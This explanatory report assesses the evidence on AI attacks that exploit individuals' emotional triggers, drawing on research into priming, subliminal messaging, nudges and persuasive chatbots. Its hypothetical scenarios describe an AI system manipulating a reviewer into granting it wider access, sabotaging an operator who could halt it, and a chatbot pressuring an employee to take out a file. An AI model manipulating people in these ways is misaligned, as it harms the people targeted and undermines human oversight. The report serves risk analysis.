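# How plausible are AI attacks that exploit individual emotional triggers?

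## The scenario and what it would have to get right

An emotional trigger is a cue that reliably sets off a strong feeling or urge in a particular person because of that person's history. For example, the sight of a bar can set off a craving in someone who used to drink there every night, but not in a stranger walking past. Some writers on AI risk worry that an AI system could learn a chosen person's triggers and then steer that person with small, well-chosen cues. This worry draws on addiction medicine, mood research, advertising, experiments on unconscious influence, and recent trials of persuasive chatbots. The quality of the evidence varies greatly across these fields.

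According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice for the most advanced AI models names four risks that developers must always assess: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack and loss of control over the AI itself. Harmful manipulation includes much more than attacks that exploit one person's emotional triggers. Three imagined cases illustrate this narrower kind.

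In Scenario A, a reviewer at an AI company reads reports that an AI system has drafted and decides whether to give that system wider access to the company's computers. The system scatters words related to trust and friendship across his screen, and he notices no pattern. The attack is meant to make him more trusting so that he approves the access.

In Scenario B, an operator with the authority to halt a large computing system has been sober for some months after years of alcohol dependence. An attacker infers this from the operator's data and adds images of drinking to what he sees online. The attacker hopes the operator will crave alcohol, drink, and be absent or careless on the day that matters.

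In Scenario C, an employee lives alone and has felt low for a long time. Every evening she talks to a chatbot she has become attached to. One evening the chatbot starts to pressure her to copy a file out of her employer's network.

The attacker in each case could be a person using an AI tool or an AI system acting for itself. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers both criminals who use generated messages to extract money or information and AI systems that manipulate people to escape oversight. Which kind of attacker it is makes little difference to the target, so the same evidence about people applies to both.

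The scenarios differ in their pathway, the route by which a cue or message might change what someone does. Scenario A depends on behavioural priming, the claim that incidental exposure to words or images changes later behaviour without the person noticing the link. Scenario B depends on cue-induced craving, the strong desire for a drug that people report when they encounter something they associate with it. Scenario C depends on low mood, attachment and pressure, and needs no hidden cue. Evidence that refutes one pathway would not necessarily refute the other two.

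### Five steps

The attacker has to do five things in order: find the trigger, deliver the cue, change the person's state, change the person's behaviour, and gain something from that behaviour. Security researchers divide computer intrusions into similar steps. Bengio and colleagues describe a "cyberattack chain" that runs from reconnaissance, through exploiting a software flaw, to achieving the intruder's goal.

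The attack in Scenario B works only if several things go right. The attacker must learn that the operator used to drink and which cues still affect him, since a man who drank alone at home may feel nothing at a picture of a crowded pub. The cue must appear on a screen he is looking at and produce a craving strong enough to matter. He must then drink, rather than ring a friend, go for a run or wait for the craving to pass. Finally, his drinking must help the attacker, which it won't if he calls in sick and a well-rested colleague takes the shift.

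Written as probabilities, with the vertical bar read as "given":

P(success) = P(find) × P(deliver | find) × P(state | find, deliver) × P(behaviour | find, deliver, state) × P(gain | all of the above)

Because the probabilities are multiplied, the whole attack can't be more likely to succeed than its least likely step, however good the attacker is at the other four. Moderate odds also shrink quickly when multiplied. If each of the five steps succeeds half the time, all five succeed in about one of every thirty-two attempts.

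It is easy to misuse this formula in the sceptic's favour by multiplying five population averages, which gives a number that is too small. Each factor is conditional on the steps before it, and a conditional chance can be far higher than the average one. In scenario B, the fourth factor is the chance that a man in recovery drinks once an attacker has found his particular trigger and a craving has taken hold. That is much higher than the chance for an average adult on an average day. Overestimating the risk from laboratory results is just as common a mistake. In a typical study the participant sits in a quiet room and looks at what the experimenter puts in front of her, so the second step is guaranteed, and the study usually stops at the third or fourth. A strong result there is not evidence about the first or last step.

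### Manipulation, and the difference between harm and control

Cohen (2025) observes in *An Elusive Concept* that philosophers still lack a broad theory of manipulation, and locates it among rational persuasion, deception and coercion. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind needed something they could measure for *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, and their definitions are the most practical for this report. They define persuasion as any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion does this with facts and reasons that the person can examine and reject. Manipulation does it by deliberately bypassing or weakening the person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception, the deliberate creation of false beliefs, is a special case of manipulation.

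Coercion falls outside the definition because it forcibly restricts the person's choices. If the chatbot in scenario C threatened to publish the employee's private messages, that would be blackmail, and it would work on people with no special triggers.

Many people would also require manipulation to be hidden, which suits scenario A but fits scenario C badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) groups the rival theories by whether they stress bypassing reason, trickery or pressure. It also notes that guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure are hard to miss, yet most people call them manipulative, which counts against the hidden-influence view. One possible fix is to require only that the intention be hidden. Scenario B would then qualify, since the operator sees the picture of a drink but does not know that anyone put it there for him.

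The same entry distinguishes ordinary manipulation from the "global" kind discussed in debates about free will, where an outside power reprograms most of a person's mind. None of the three scenarios requires global manipulation, though talk of AI mind control tends to shift from the ordinary kind to the global one. The entry's list of everyday tactics includes some much like scenario C, such as making someone feel bad about herself and then presenting what the manipulator wants her to do as relief.

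The European Commission's text of *Recital 29*, part of the preamble to the EU's AI Act, covers stimuli "beyond human perception" and techniques that people notice but cannot control or resist. It separately mentions systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of a person or group due to factors such as age or disability. The Act bans these practices only where significant harm results or is likely. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls this a high threshold, and notes that the ban on manipulative techniques applies even when nobody intended to manipulate. The DeepMind definition, by contrast, requires a deliberate act. An attack is intentional by assumption, so this difference matters more for companion chatbots whose developers wanted only to keep users talking. According to Bengio and colleagues, such chatbots can still foster psychological dependence.

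That example points to the difference between hurting a person and controlling them, which much of the later argument depends on. Akbulut and colleagues draw a similar distinction between process harm, the wrong that any manipulative attempt does to someone's reasoning, and outcome harm, which occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the change goes against the person's own interests. They measure the two through propensity (how often a model uses manipulative tactics) and efficacy (how much people's beliefs or actions change as a result). Across nine experiments with 10,101 participants, propensity did not consistently predict efficacy. A transcript full of guilt-tripping is therefore good evidence that a model uses manipulative tactics, but poor evidence that those tactics change what people believe or do.

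Control is a stricter standard than either. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in politics*, treats manipulation as a form of power, a way of getting people to do what they were not at first inclined to do. An attacker needs a particular person to perform a particular act in time for it to be useful. The operator's relapse in scenario B would be a grave injury even if the attack failed. Injury can occur at the third step of the chain, whereas control needs all five. Reports that a cue or a chatbot has harmed people are evidence for the early steps, though writers on this subject often present them as evidence for the whole chain. An attacker can also gain control without causing injury. The reviewer in scenario A might sign, feel fine, and never learn that anything had been done to him.

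### The dispute over "clown attacks"

Users of LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI, argued at length about whether any of this could work. *AI Safety is Dropping the Ball on Clown Attacks*, by the pseudonymous user trevor (2023), argued that the technology for steering people's thoughts probably exists already. A "clown attack" associates an idea with ridiculous or low-status people so that everyone else avoids thinking about it. Trevor gave a probability of more than 70% that such attacks are common and that governments or intelligence agencies use them deliberately, and more than 90% that the human brain is highly vulnerable to them.

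Clown attacks were an example of a more general argument about data. Social media companies record how millions of people respond to millions of posts, including how fast they scroll past each one. A multi-armed bandit algorithm (a program that tries many options, measures the results and shifts towards whatever does best) can search that data for combinations of posts that move people in a chosen direction. It needs no theory of why they work, and it doesn't have to study the target for long because it can start from whatever worked on similar people. If so, academic psychology would be a poor guide to what is possible, because it uses small samples and depends on someone having a clever hypothesis.

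One commenter answered that attempts to repeat the priming experiments had failed even in controlled laboratories, so there was little reason to expect better results in a living room, even one covered in sensors. The commenter described the brain as a noisy organ with chaotic dynamics and said the post's comparison with "zero days" (software flaws that an attacker can exploit before the maker knows of them) was wrong. They also argued that targeted adverts still fail, even though advertising companies hold enormous amounts of data and no form of behavioural influence has had more money and effort behind it.

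The author replied that advertisers who complain of poor results lack the data that the largest technology companies and intelligence agencies have. The author also argued that adverts that predict too well frighten users away, and that platforms learn to hold back because this is easy to measure. *(4 min read) An intuitive explanation of the AI influence situation*, a shorter piece by the same author, uses this to explain why more than 95% of adverts seem badly matched, but gives no source for the figure. The author added that the method can work even if any single tactic often fails, because the algorithm keeps trying. For the same reason, the author considered an hour a day on social media dangerous, but not a single look at a screen. The author agreed, however, that these exploits are "very squishy and unreliable" compared with real zero days in software.

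The commenter's argument about advertising is more convincing. A company able to predict and steer purchases would earn a fortune, and if platforms are assumed to miss on purpose, good and bad adverts become equally good evidence of a hidden capability. The same problem runs through *AI Safety is Dropping the Ball on Clown Attacks*. It concedes that a world taken over by such technology would look much like one where the technology had never existed, then places the burden of proof on those who think our minds are safe. The long passage it quotes from the media scholar Mark Andrejevic is more careful. Andrejevic describes predictive analytics as actuarial, meaning that it deals in probabilities for groups, and leaves open whether the power to predict behaviour will become a power to manage it.

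Still, the sceptical case is narrower than it sounds. The priming failures are very damaging to scenario A, but they have almost no bearing on craving or a lonely person's attachment to a chatbot, neither of which depends on priming. Another reader of the post made a similar mistake by offering junk food, which adds perhaps 5% to a person's daily calories, as the human version of a zero day. A third replied that religions, parties and nations already get people to act against their own interests, using well-known methods. That seems right, and it is a reason to take scenario C more seriously than the scenarios with hidden cues.

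The point about repetition is correct in some settings and wrong in others. Suppose a tactic works on average once in a hundred tries. If the tries are independent, a hundred of them give a 63% chance of at least one success. But if the tactic always works on one person in a hundred and never works on the rest, a hundred tries on one chosen person still give a 1% chance, while a single try on each of a hundred people gives 63%. So repetition greatly helps a fraudster who will take money from anybody, but it may do very little for an attacker who needs to manipulate the one operator on duty.

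That attacker would also have little feedback to learn from. A platform can learn what keeps people scrolling because it observes the result billions of times. Nobody has a billion examples of reviewers wrongly granting access to a computer system, and a clumsy attempt may alert the reviewer. The post's answer is to use data from similar people, which is reasonable in principle, but how well that works for one individual's triggers is an empirical question. One reader suggested that the author meant a slow drift across whole populations, with small effects on any one person. If so, the post and the three scenarios are about different things.

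### Reading the numbers

Settling any of this takes experiments, and four statistical terms recur in them.

The effect size d is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations. The standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely individuals spread around their average. If one group averages 103 on a test, another averages 100, and the standard deviation is 15, then d is 0.2. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen member of the first group would outscore a randomly chosen member of the second about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. An effect of that size can matter to a government that writes to ten million people, but it is not much to rely on when trying to influence one reviewer.

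The odds ratio is the odds of an outcome in one group divided by the odds in another, and 1 means no difference. If 20 of 100 people in one group miss a shift and 10 of 100 in the other do, the odds are 20 to 80 and 10 to 90, and the ratio is 2.25. The number of additional people affected depends on both the ratio and the starting rate. If an outcome happens to one person in a thousand, an odds ratio of 2.25 raises that to a little over two in a thousand.

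A close replication repeats a study using the original method as exactly as possible. If an experiment on 40 people finds d = 0.7 and a close replication on 400 finds d = 0.05, the second result deserves far more weight, because chance alone can easily shift the estimate by 0.6 in either direction with 40 people but only by about 0.2 with 400.

Publication bias is the tendency for positive results to be published while null results are not. If ten studies test an effect that does not exist, two might find d = 0.4 and d = 0.5 by chance, while the other eight find no effect or the reverse. If journals publish only those two, the average published effect will be d = 0.45, and adding more studies selected the same way will not correct it.

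## Behavioural priming and its failed replications

Scenario A, in which friendly words are scattered across a reviewer's screen, draws on psychology experiments where incidental words seemed to change how people walked, waited and answered quiz questions. Other laboratories have since repeated many of these experiments and found almost no effect. However, two large meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many earlier ones) still report a real effect.

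### From a word to an action

A prime is a word or picture that sets off the supposed process. For example, reading the word "wrinkle" activates the concept of old age, making it easier to bring to mind for a while. The activation spreads to ideas the reader associates with old age, including the stereotype that old people are slow. The next step, from thought to behaviour, is disputed. Psychologists call it the perception-behaviour link. According to this theory, people use overlapping mental representations to recognise slow movement in others and to move slowly themselves, so a reader in whom "slow" is active will walk more slowly without deciding to.

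Bargh, Chen and Burrows (1996), in *Automaticity of Social Behavior*, drew on older work to support this. William James had argued in 1890 that thinking of a movement already begins to produce it, and even newborns imitate what they see. A 1983 experiment had found that people primed with hostile words gave a stranger longer electric shocks. Bargh and colleagues pointed out that the experimenter had told those people to give shocks, so the prime had only changed an act they already intended. They wanted to show that a prime could produce behaviour nobody had asked for. A weaker effect could be enough for an attacker, since the reviewer in scenario A has to decide one way or the other anyway.

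Semantic priming, which covers only the first part of this chain, is sound. Someone who has just read "nurse" recognises the word "doctor" faster than someone who has just read "cat". The usual explanation is that activation has already spread from "nurse" to "doctor", so the reader needs less information from the page to recognise "doctor". Pashler, Coburn and Harris (2012), in *Priming of Social Distance?*, note that hundreds of laboratories have directly replicated such effects, usually by testing each person many times in each condition.

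The effect is also small. Pashler and colleagues calculated d = 0.06 for one careful study in which 80 people each gave 80 responses per condition. They calculated d = 1.06 for the best-known behavioural priming result, that words about old age slow people's walking. Another study reported that seeing an American flag changed people's opinion of President Obama eight months later, with d = 0.44.

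These sizes are the reverse of what we would expect. Behavioural priming needs everything that semantic priming needs, and then the person must also connect old age with slow walking, adjust what he is trying to do, and carry it out. Other influences compete at every stage, so behavioural effects should be smaller than semantic ones. The comparison is only suggestive, because Pashler and colleagues used a single semantic study and did not know whether it was typical. Still, it was a reason to be suspicious before results from any of the large replications were available.

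### The classic experiments

Srull and Wyer's 1979 study set the model for later priming experiments. They asked 96 people to underline three words that made a sentence in each group of four jumbled words. For some participants 80% of the sentences described hostile acts, and for others 20%. Then, in what they believed was a separate study, the participants read about a man called Donald who did things like insisting that a waitress replace dirty silverware. In the most relevant comparison, people who had unscrambled more hostile sentences rated Donald about three points more hostile on a scale from 0 to 10.

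Three points is a huge difference for a word puzzle to make. The experiment had only four people in each of its 24 combinations of conditions. McCarthy, Skowronski and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report*, add that the published statistics may have contained an error, citing a message from Wyer. The study also measured a judgement about someone else rather than behaviour.

Bargh and colleagues used the same kind of puzzle but watched what people did afterwards. In their first experiment, 34 students unscrambled sentences containing words about rudeness, words about politeness, or neither. Each student then had to get the next task from an experimenter who was busy talking and ignored them. Students primed with rudeness waited 326 seconds on average before interrupting, compared with 519 for the neutral group and 558 for the polite one. These averages include the 21 students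 who never interrupted in the ten minutes allowed.

In the walking experiment, which came next, 30 students did the puzzle. Some had a version containing words that Americans associate with old age, such as "Florida", "bingo" and "grey", but none that referred to slowness. An assistant with a hidden stopwatch then timed each student walking 9.75 metres down a corridor. The primed students took 8.28 seconds on average and the others 7.30. A second group of 30 students gave similar averages of 8.20 and 7.23 seconds. To check whether the influence was unconscious, Bargh and colleagues questioned another 19 students straight after the puzzle, and only one had noticed any connection with old age.

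*The relation between perception and behavior* (Dijksterhuis and van Knippenberg, 1998) extended the idea to intellectual performance. In four experiments, people primed with professors or intelligence did better on general knowledge questions, and people primed with soccer hooligans or stupidity did worse. Longer priming produced larger effects, which showed no sign of fading. If these findings were right, priming would be a useful tool for an attacker who controlled a person's screen all day.

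Participants in these studies unscrambled dozens of sentences or spent minutes writing about life as a professor. A reviewer reading a technical report with a few friendly words added gets much weaker priming. So even if the laboratory results were perfectly reliable, they would fall some way short of proving scenario A.

### What happened when others repeated them

*Behavioral Priming* (Doyen, Klein and colleagues, 2012) repeated the walking study in Brussels with 120 students, timing them with infrared beams instead of a stopwatch. The primed students took 6.27 seconds and the others 6.39, a trivial difference in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

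The team suspected that the original experimenters had unknowingly influenced their participants. Bargh and colleagues had packed the puzzles in advance and picked packets at random so that the experimenter would not know which version each participant got, but the Brussels team found that a glance at the sheet was enough to tell. They ran a second experiment with 50 students and ten experimenters, all of whom knew who had received the prime. Half the experimenters expected primed students to walk slowly, and the other half expected them to walk fast. Primed students walked more slowly than the others when the experimenter expected them to (6.95 seconds against 6.52). When the experimenter expected them to walk fast, there was no real difference (6.07 against 6.01), although the experimenters' own stopwatches showed primed students walking faster.

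Doyen and colleagues concluded that unconscious priming is real but works only when something in the surroundings, such as the experimenter's manner, also suggests the primed behaviour. That is a strong conclusion to draw from about a dozen students in each condition. The stopwatch result is more useful because it shows how an experimenter's expectations can produce a priming effect in the data when the participants have not changed their behaviour.

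The test of the hostility effect was far larger. McCarthy, Skowronski and colleagues coordinated 26 laboratories, which all followed a plan that Wyer had reviewed. They renamed Donald "Ronald" to avoid thoughts of Donald Trump. The 22 laboratories that recruited enough people had 5,610 participants in total. In those laboratories, participants who had unscrambled mostly hostile sentences rated Ronald 0.08 points more hostile on the 0 to 10 scale. The difference was 0.07 points across all 26 laboratories, compared with about 3 in the original study. Participants primed with mostly hostile sentences also rated a list of ambiguous acts, such as refusing to let a salesperson into the house, as slightly less hostile. McCarthy and colleagues estimated the effect on Ronald's ratings at about d = 0.06, and calculated that an 80% chance of detecting it would require 4,362 people in each group.

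Wyer had warned that the setting might matter. In 1979 small groups worked in a quiet laboratory, whereas many participants in the replication sat in lecture halls with a thick booklet of tasks. *A Multi-Site Collaborative Study of the Hostile Priming Effect* (McCarthy, Gervais and colleagues, 2021) tested this objection in the laboratory. The close replication, with 2,123 people at 29 sites, found an effect of d = 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero even with a sample that large.

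The professor effect also failed to replicate. Dijksterhuis helped to write the plan for O'Donnell, Nelson and colleagues (2018), *Registered Replication Report*, and 40 laboratories collected data. The original difference in quiz performance was 13%, but it was only 0.14% among the 4,493 people in the 23 laboratories that met the recruitment rules. Dijksterhuis and his colleagues had rerun the experiment twice beforehand and found an effect of 8 or 9% in men and practically none in women. The project therefore tested men and women separately, but this difference between the sexes did not appear either.

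A single replication could fail by chance. In *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024) collected every close replication they could find, 70 in all, covering 49 original findings. The replications had 30,372 participants in total, compared with 3,087 in the original studies. The average effect fell from d = 0.72 in the originals to 0.14 in the replications, and 94% of the replications found a smaller effect than the study they repeated. Only 12 of the 70 (17%) found a statistically significant effect in the original direction, meaning one that would be unlikely to arise by chance if the prime did nothing.

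All 12 of those successes came from teams that included an author of the original study.

| Replication team | Replications | Significant in the original direction | Average d | Range expected for a new study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes an original author | 18 | 12 | 0.40 | −0.24 to 1.05 |
| Independent | 52 | 0 | 0.002 | −0.02 to 0.03 |

The original researchers may have known something about running these experiments that they never wrote down. But more than 160 researchers took part in the independent replications, and it is unlikely that none of them knew it too. Flexibility in the analysis is the more likely explanation. A researcher who hopes for a result can drop a measure that didn't work, or stop collecting data when the results look favourable, without intending to cheat. Preregistration limits this by making researchers publish their plan in advance. Only 1 of the 27 preregistered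 replications succeeded, compared with 11 of the 43 others, although that difference did not hold up in one of the alternative analyses. Mac Giolla and colleagues also cite a published reply in which Dijksterhuis himself raised the possibility that loose research practices explain why many priming effects fail to replicate.

Defenders of priming also argue that the effects are delicate and depend on context. This is a reasonable explanation for one failed replication, but it can explain 52 only if every independent team happened to test under some unknown condition that cancels the effect. A better objection is that sceptics may have chosen to retest the weakest findings. The independent teams retested only 35 findings, which were not a random sample of the field.

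The review also left out experiments that test the same person repeatedly with different primes, because most do not report the figures needed to calculate d. McCarthy and colleagues suggest that these designs, which leave only a brief delay between prime and response, may be a more promising place to look for priming effects. One published example found that words like "gamble" made people more likely to bet in a simulated card game. If any form of behavioural priming is real, it may be a small, brief influence on a choice the person is already making, which is closer to the reviewer's situation than walking down a corridor is.

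Newer experiments have not overturned the failed replications. FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research, keeps an atlas of replications. Its entry for the walking study, *Automaticity of social behavior*, lists two repeats, from 2011 and 2012, and both failed. Its entry for the professor study, *The relation between perception and behavior*, lists only the 2018 project. According to *Priming MAY Work* (2026), a post on Replication Index, a blog that audits psychological research, priming studies have largely disappeared from social psychology journals. Researchers in 2026 mostly argue about how to interpret the old data.

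### Why meta-analyses still find an effect

Weingarten, Chen and colleagues (2016) pooled 352 effects from 133 studies that measured people's behaviour after they had incidentally seen words. The average effect was about d = 0.35, and the team concluded that publication bias had inflated it only slightly. In *Priming Behavior*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023) pooled 862 effects from 351 studies and also concluded that the effect is real and survives the best available corrections for bias.

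The two methods give different answers because a meta-analysis includes only the studies that researchers chose to write up, whereas researchers report a preregistered replication whatever the outcome, particularly when dozens of laboratories have signed up in advance.

The original studies' small samples make this worse. They averaged 63 participants, or about 31 in each of two groups. With groups that small, a result is statistically significant only if d is around 0.5 or higher. If many teams test a prime that has no effect, about one in forty will get a significant result in the predicted direction by chance, and those results will average about d = 0.6. Publication bias favours those results, so the published average stays well above zero even though some weaker results are also published.

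Weak results can also be reported as successes. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) describes a 1998 paper in which the old-age effect was only about a quarter of a standard deviation and not statistically significant. The researchers treated its disappearance as a condition of a new effect rather than as a failure to replicate. By 2012 the old-age literature had 12 studies in 8 articles. Replication Index pooled them and found that the likely true effect in a new study ranged from −0.1 to +1.0. The Brussels result was therefore surprising only to people who had counted the positive studies without considering how much their results varied.

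Statistical corrections are meant to estimate missing results, for instance by checking whether small studies report larger effects than big ones. They depend on assumptions about why results are missing, which nobody can observe directly. Professor priming is an example of how this can go wrong. In 2017 a researcher applied p-curve, which examines the distribution of significant results, to 16 published studies and concluded that they contained real evidence. The following year O'Donnell and colleagues found almost no effect.

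The meta-analyses also combine very different kinds of prime. Dai and colleagues included studies that primed action with the word "go" and studies that primed religion with the word "church". The average of such a mixture can be positive even if most kinds of prime don't work. Replication Index's *Priming* (2026) criticises Dai and colleagues for not reporting a prediction interval (the range in which the effect of a new study would probably fall), and reports that a reanalysis gives very wide intervals that include negative effects. The criticism is fair, and it matters here because an attacker needs to know what the next prime will do rather than the average of 862 effects.

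The replications deserve much more weight for the primes that independent teams have tested. They were larger, their publication did not depend on what they found, and their results agree closely. The meta-analyses still leave open the possibility that some untested kind of prime works.

Suppose they are right anyway, and d is 0.35. Suppose also that a reviewer approves a request whenever his inclination to approve passes some threshold, and that he would normally approve 10% of requests like this one. A shift of 0.35 standard deviations raises that to about 18%, while the d of 0.06 from the large hostility replication raises it to about 11%. For requests he would otherwise approve half the time, the figures are about 64% and 52%. The larger shift would help an attacker who can try repeatedly without raising suspicion, but most attempts would still fail against a reviewer inclined to refuse.

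### Could a prime be fitted to one person?

A defender of scenario A can accept all of this but reply that the experiments gave everyone the same words. Perhaps "friend" makes one reviewer more trusting and makes another, whose friend once cheated him, more suspicious. The two effects would cancel in the average, and the replications would find no effect. An AI system that knew which kind of person it was dealing with could then choose the right word for him.

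This is the best defence available, and it makes a prediction that can be checked. If a prime pushes some people up and others down, the average stays put but the primed group spreads out. Suppose each person's score without the prime is Y, and the prime adds an amount T that differs from person to person. If T is unrelated to Y, then:

variance of the primed group = variance of Y + variance of T

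If the unit is the unprimed group's standard deviation, the variance of Y, which is the standard deviation squared, is 1. If T averages zero across people and has a standard deviation of 0.5, its variance is 0.25, so the primed group's variance is 1.25, or 25% higher. If T also follows a bell curve, about one person in six would move by at least 0.5 in the direction the attacker wants, and as many would move that far the other way. Researchers running an ordinary replication would report that the prime had failed, because its average effect is zero.

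Comparing the two groups' variances would usually reveal it. With 500 people in each group, the standard test detects a 25% difference in variance about seven times in ten, or eight times in ten if it looks only for an increase. With 60 in each group, as in the first Brussels experiment, it detects that difference only about one time in seven. The large multi-laboratory projects have easily enough people for this test.

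The calculation's most fragile assumption is that T is unrelated to Y. If the prime tends to make people who would have judged harshly more lenient, and those who would have been lenient harsher, their scores would move closer together and offset the extra spread. With the numbers above, a correlation of only −0.25 between T and Y would cancel the increase in variance completely. So equal variances would make large individual effects less likely without ruling them out.

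The standard test also assumes that scores roughly follow a bell curve, since a few extreme values can inflate a variance. The scale must leave room for scores to rise or fall, because someone who already gives a 10 cannot go higher. The comparison group must not receive a prime. In the professor project both groups did, so individual reactions could have increased the variance in both. If only a very small minority reacts, the effect on the variance is also small. For example, if 2% of people move by two standard deviations, half of them up and half down, the variance rises by only 8%.

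Nobody seems to have published this test on the large replications. Mac Giolla and colleagues examined variation between studies and found that the independent replications differed from one another no more than chance would produce. This counts against the idea that primes work in some places or populations and not in others, but it is little evidence about whether individuals within a study respond differently.

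The first Brussels experiment may support the defence, but the students' individual times need to be checked before drawing that conclusion. The walking times of the primed students had a standard deviation of 2.15 seconds, nearly twice the 1.11 of the unprimed students. Doyen and colleagues reported both figures but did not compare them. A gap that large would almost never arise by chance if walking times followed a bell curve, but they often don't, and a single student who took 20 seconds would account for nearly all of it. The primed groups also varied more in the second experiment (0.36 against 0.31 seconds with one set of experimenters, and 0.57 against 0.39 with the other), though such gaps are common with so few students in each group.

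Attempts to find out who responds to primes have produced little. In a test on 41 students, Bargh and colleagues found no sign that racial attitudes changed the effect of a racial prime (faces shown subliminally). O'Donnell and colleagues did not find the difference between men and women that the original researchers expected. An earlier study of why people differ in their response to the old-age prime reported an effect on walking speed, but Doyen and colleagues criticised its timing method.

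The second hostility project came closest to tailoring. Besides using the standard materials, each laboratory wrote at least 50 hostile phrases and used the 24 that local students found most aggressive. With 2,579 participants, the locally chosen phrases gave d = 0.05, no better than the standard ones. McCarthy and colleagues fitted the primes to a student population, so this doesn't settle whether a prime could be fitted to an individual. The same data could help answer that, since the comparison group saw no hostile phrases and each group had more than a thousand people.

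Comparing variances would still only show that people differ. To steer a particular reviewer, an attacker would also need that person to respond to a given word the same way from one day to the next. Researchers could test this by giving the same people the same primes on several days and checking whether each person's responses are consistent. A recovering alcoholic's response to a picture of a drink is a different case, because it comes from years of learning to associate the picture with alcohol. A reviewer has no comparable learned response to the word "friend" on a screen unless something in their own life has produced one.

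## Subliminal messages, nudges and covert slants

In most of the priming experiments, participants could see the words but didn't know their purpose. An attacker could also show a message too briefly to be seen, arrange a screen so that one option is easier to choose, or write text that looks neutral but takes a side. People rarely notice any of these. The evidence is weakest for messages that nobody can see and strongest for slanted text that people read and think about.

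### Messages too brief to see

A subliminal message appears too briefly or faintly for a person to perceive it consciously. The idea became famous in 1957, when the American market researcher James Vicary claimed that flashing "Eat Popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" on a New Jersey cinema screen for a tiny fraction of a second had raised popcorn sales by more than half and Coca-Cola sales by 18%. The public was ready to believe him. *The new hidden persuaders?* (Rhodes, 2019) describes a bestseller from the same year in which the journalist Vance Packard warned that advertising agencies were using psychologists to probe people's hidden weaknesses. In 1962 Vicary admitted that he had collected too little data to mean anything, and psychologists now regard the study as a fabrication.

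Genuine experiments found much smaller effects. Replication Index's *Is Subliminal Manipulation Really the Threat?* reports that a 1996 meta-analysis of 23 studies found a correlation of r = .059 between subliminal advertising and consumer choice, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If half of all shoppers chose a certain brand, a correlation of that size would mean that about 53% of those who received the hidden message chose it, compared with 47% of those who did not. Even this estimate may be too high, because the studies date from before preregistration became common.

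In the best-known later study, a Dutch one from 2006, Karremans, Stroebe and Claus flashed the brand name "Lipton Ice" for 23 milliseconds at a time while students did a visual task. They then asked the students to choose between Lipton Ice and a mineral water. The hidden name made thirsty students more likely to choose Lipton Ice but had no clear effect on the others. In a second experiment the researchers made some students thirsty with a salty sweet, and again the effect appeared only in the thirsty group. In a 2011 follow-up, an overlapping team found that the effect also depended on habit, as the message worked only on people who did not already habitually drink the advertised brand.

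If these results are right, a subliminal message can influence which of two drinks a thirsty person chooses, but it cannot make someone thirsty. An independent test in 2015 using the sports drink Powerade gave only limited support for the effect on choice. Replication Index concludes that the positive findings are not robust and that nobody knows whether or when subliminal persuasion works.

Delivery is also harder outside a laboratory. The Dutch students were staring at the exact spot where the name appeared. A reviewer at his desk may be looking elsewhere. The attacker can't enlarge the message or show it for longer without making it visible.

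### Nudges and defaults

A nudge changes how options are presented without removing any of them or making them much more expensive. Examples include putting fruit at the front of a canteen, telling people how much electricity their neighbours use, and enrolling employees in a pension scheme unless they opt out. People can usually see the arrangement but don't notice that it affects them.

Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled more than 440 effects from over two million people and found an average of d = 0.43, with signs of moderate publication bias. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in their reply *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data with a method that averages over several models of how journals select results. The estimate fell to d = 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14.

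As with priming, such corrections are uncertain, so it helps to have data in which no studies are missing. For *RCTs to Scale* (2022), DellaVigna and Linos obtained records of every trial run by two American nudge units, teams that test nudges for government agencies. Across 126 trials with 23 million people, the average nudge raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. They attributed most of the gap to publication bias, made worse by small samples.

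The title of Maier and colleagues' reply seems too strong, since the government figure of 1.4 percentage points is small but clearly above zero. With an effect of that size, an attacker with one target would have about a one in seventy chance of changing what that person does.

Nudges differ greatly around that average. Maier and colleagues found good evidence that nudges which supply information or reminders do very little on average, but the evidence was inconclusive for nudges that change the structure of a choice. The main structural nudge is the default, which is what happens if a person does nothing. Hardly any of the government trials changed a default. In 2001, Madrian and Shea studied a large American company that had begun enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically. Participation among these employees was 86%, compared with about 49% among similar employees hired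 when they had to sign up themselves. A 2019 meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues found an average effect of d = 0.68 across 58 studies of defaults, although the effects varied widely and publication bias may have inflated that average too.

Defaults work partly because people put off decisions or don't care much about them, so they are weaker when people already know what they want. Bronchetti and colleagues reported in 2013 that putting part of low-income Americans' tax refunds into savings bonds, unless they opted out, had no effect on how much they saved. Many of them already had plans for the money.

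In scenario A, if the company's software grants a request unless the reviewer objects within an hour, the request could get through simply because he is busy, without any psychological trick. But the company normally designs that software and can make refusal the default. An attacker who could redesign the approval process would already have much of the access he wanted.

### Slanted suggestions and slanted advice

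An AI system that drafts reports for a reviewer can choose which facts to mention and how to describe them, and the reviewer will read the result closely because that is his job. No experiment has tested this exact situation, but some have tested writing and shopping assistants with a hidden bias.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote unaided. The rest used a writing assistant based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, which offered to continue their text whenever they paused. Without telling the participants, the researchers had instructed the model to argue that social media is good for society in one group and bad in the other.

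Participants with a biased assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue the assistant's side in their posts. In a later survey, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided (d = 0.22). The critical assistant shifted opinions the other way by a similar amount (d = 0.19).

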